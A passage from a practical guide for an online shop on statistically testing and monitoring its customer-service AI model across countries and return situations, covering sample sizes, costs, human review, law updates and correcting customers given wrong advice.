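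With 12 situations and 4 countries, there are 48 combinations. Testing each of them 300 times takes 14,400 conversations.

The shop could run 300 test conversations in total, but then each combination would get only about six. If the assistant failed on one combination 20% of the time, there would be a 26% chance that none of its six conversations showed the problem. The average error rate could then be low even if customers in Oslo were getting bad advice.

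Even 14,400 conversations give 95% confidence only for each combination separately. If all 48 had an error rate of 1%, two or three would probably pass by luck. To be 95% confident about all of them at once, the shop would need 684 error-free conversations per combination, or 32,832 in total.

The calculation also requires the conversations to be independent. Sending "Can I return my phone?" 300 times tests only that sentence. Real customers misspell words, leave out dates and ask about two products at once, so the test messages should vary in the same way.

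If the test finds a mistake, the shop has to fix the cause and run a fresh set of conversations. Repeating the test on an unchanged assistant until it passes wouldn't show that the assistant works. A shop that wants to allow one mistake in each combination can plan for 473 conversations from the start, which gives about the same confidence as 300 with no mistakes.

Running the conversations usually costs less than having a person review the answers. At an illustrative €0.03 each, 14,400 conversations would cost €432, but reviewing them at one minute per answer would take 240 hours. A rule table reduces this work because code can check all 48 entries directly. Repeated conversations are then needed only to test what varies, such as how the model words a rule and what it leaves out. A small shop could start with the questions where a mistake would harm customers most.

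### Monitoring and updates after launch

The Competition and Markets Authority expects testing before launch and regular human review afterwards. For that review, sampling a fixed number of conversations from each country is more informative than sampling purely at random. If 3% of conversations come from Norway, a random sample of 300 will include only about nine Norwegian ones. If reviewers check 75 from each country and find no errors in one country's sample, that country's error rate is probably below about 4%.

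The shop should also look for signs that the software chose the wrong country, such as a customer replying "But I live in Norway", an employee reversing the assistant's refusal, or a sudden rise in refusals in one country. These signs help the shop find faults quickly, but they don't give a fair estimate of the error rate because many misled customers never complain.

The shop should assign one person to track the law in each country. When a law changes, that person adds a new entry with a start date and keeps the old one for earlier purchases. The shop can prepare entries for proposals such as the Digital Fairness Act, but it should not activate them until the final law applies. If nobody has checked an entry by its review date, the assistant should send questions about it to an employee.

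A change in one entry requires new tests for that country and a smaller set for the others, in case their answers changed unexpectedly. A new model or system prompt can affect every answer, so it requires repeating the full test. The shop should use a fixed version of the model where the provider allows it, and run a few standard questions every day to catch unannounced changes.

The website and the product feeds need the same updates as the assistant. Google requires the return policy in its system to match the one on the shop's site. If the shop generates the website, the feeds and the assistant's policy information from one set of data, the assistant is less likely to promise a 30-day return period while a shopping agent reads 14 days.

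When the shop discovers a wrong rule, it should first stop the assistant from using it, then check the log for customers who received an answer based on that version. Suppose that for three weeks the Norwegian entry wrongly gave a two-year limit for complaints. The shop can find everyone in Norway who asked about a faulty phone in that time and send them the correct answer. It should do so quickly, before they run out of time to complain.
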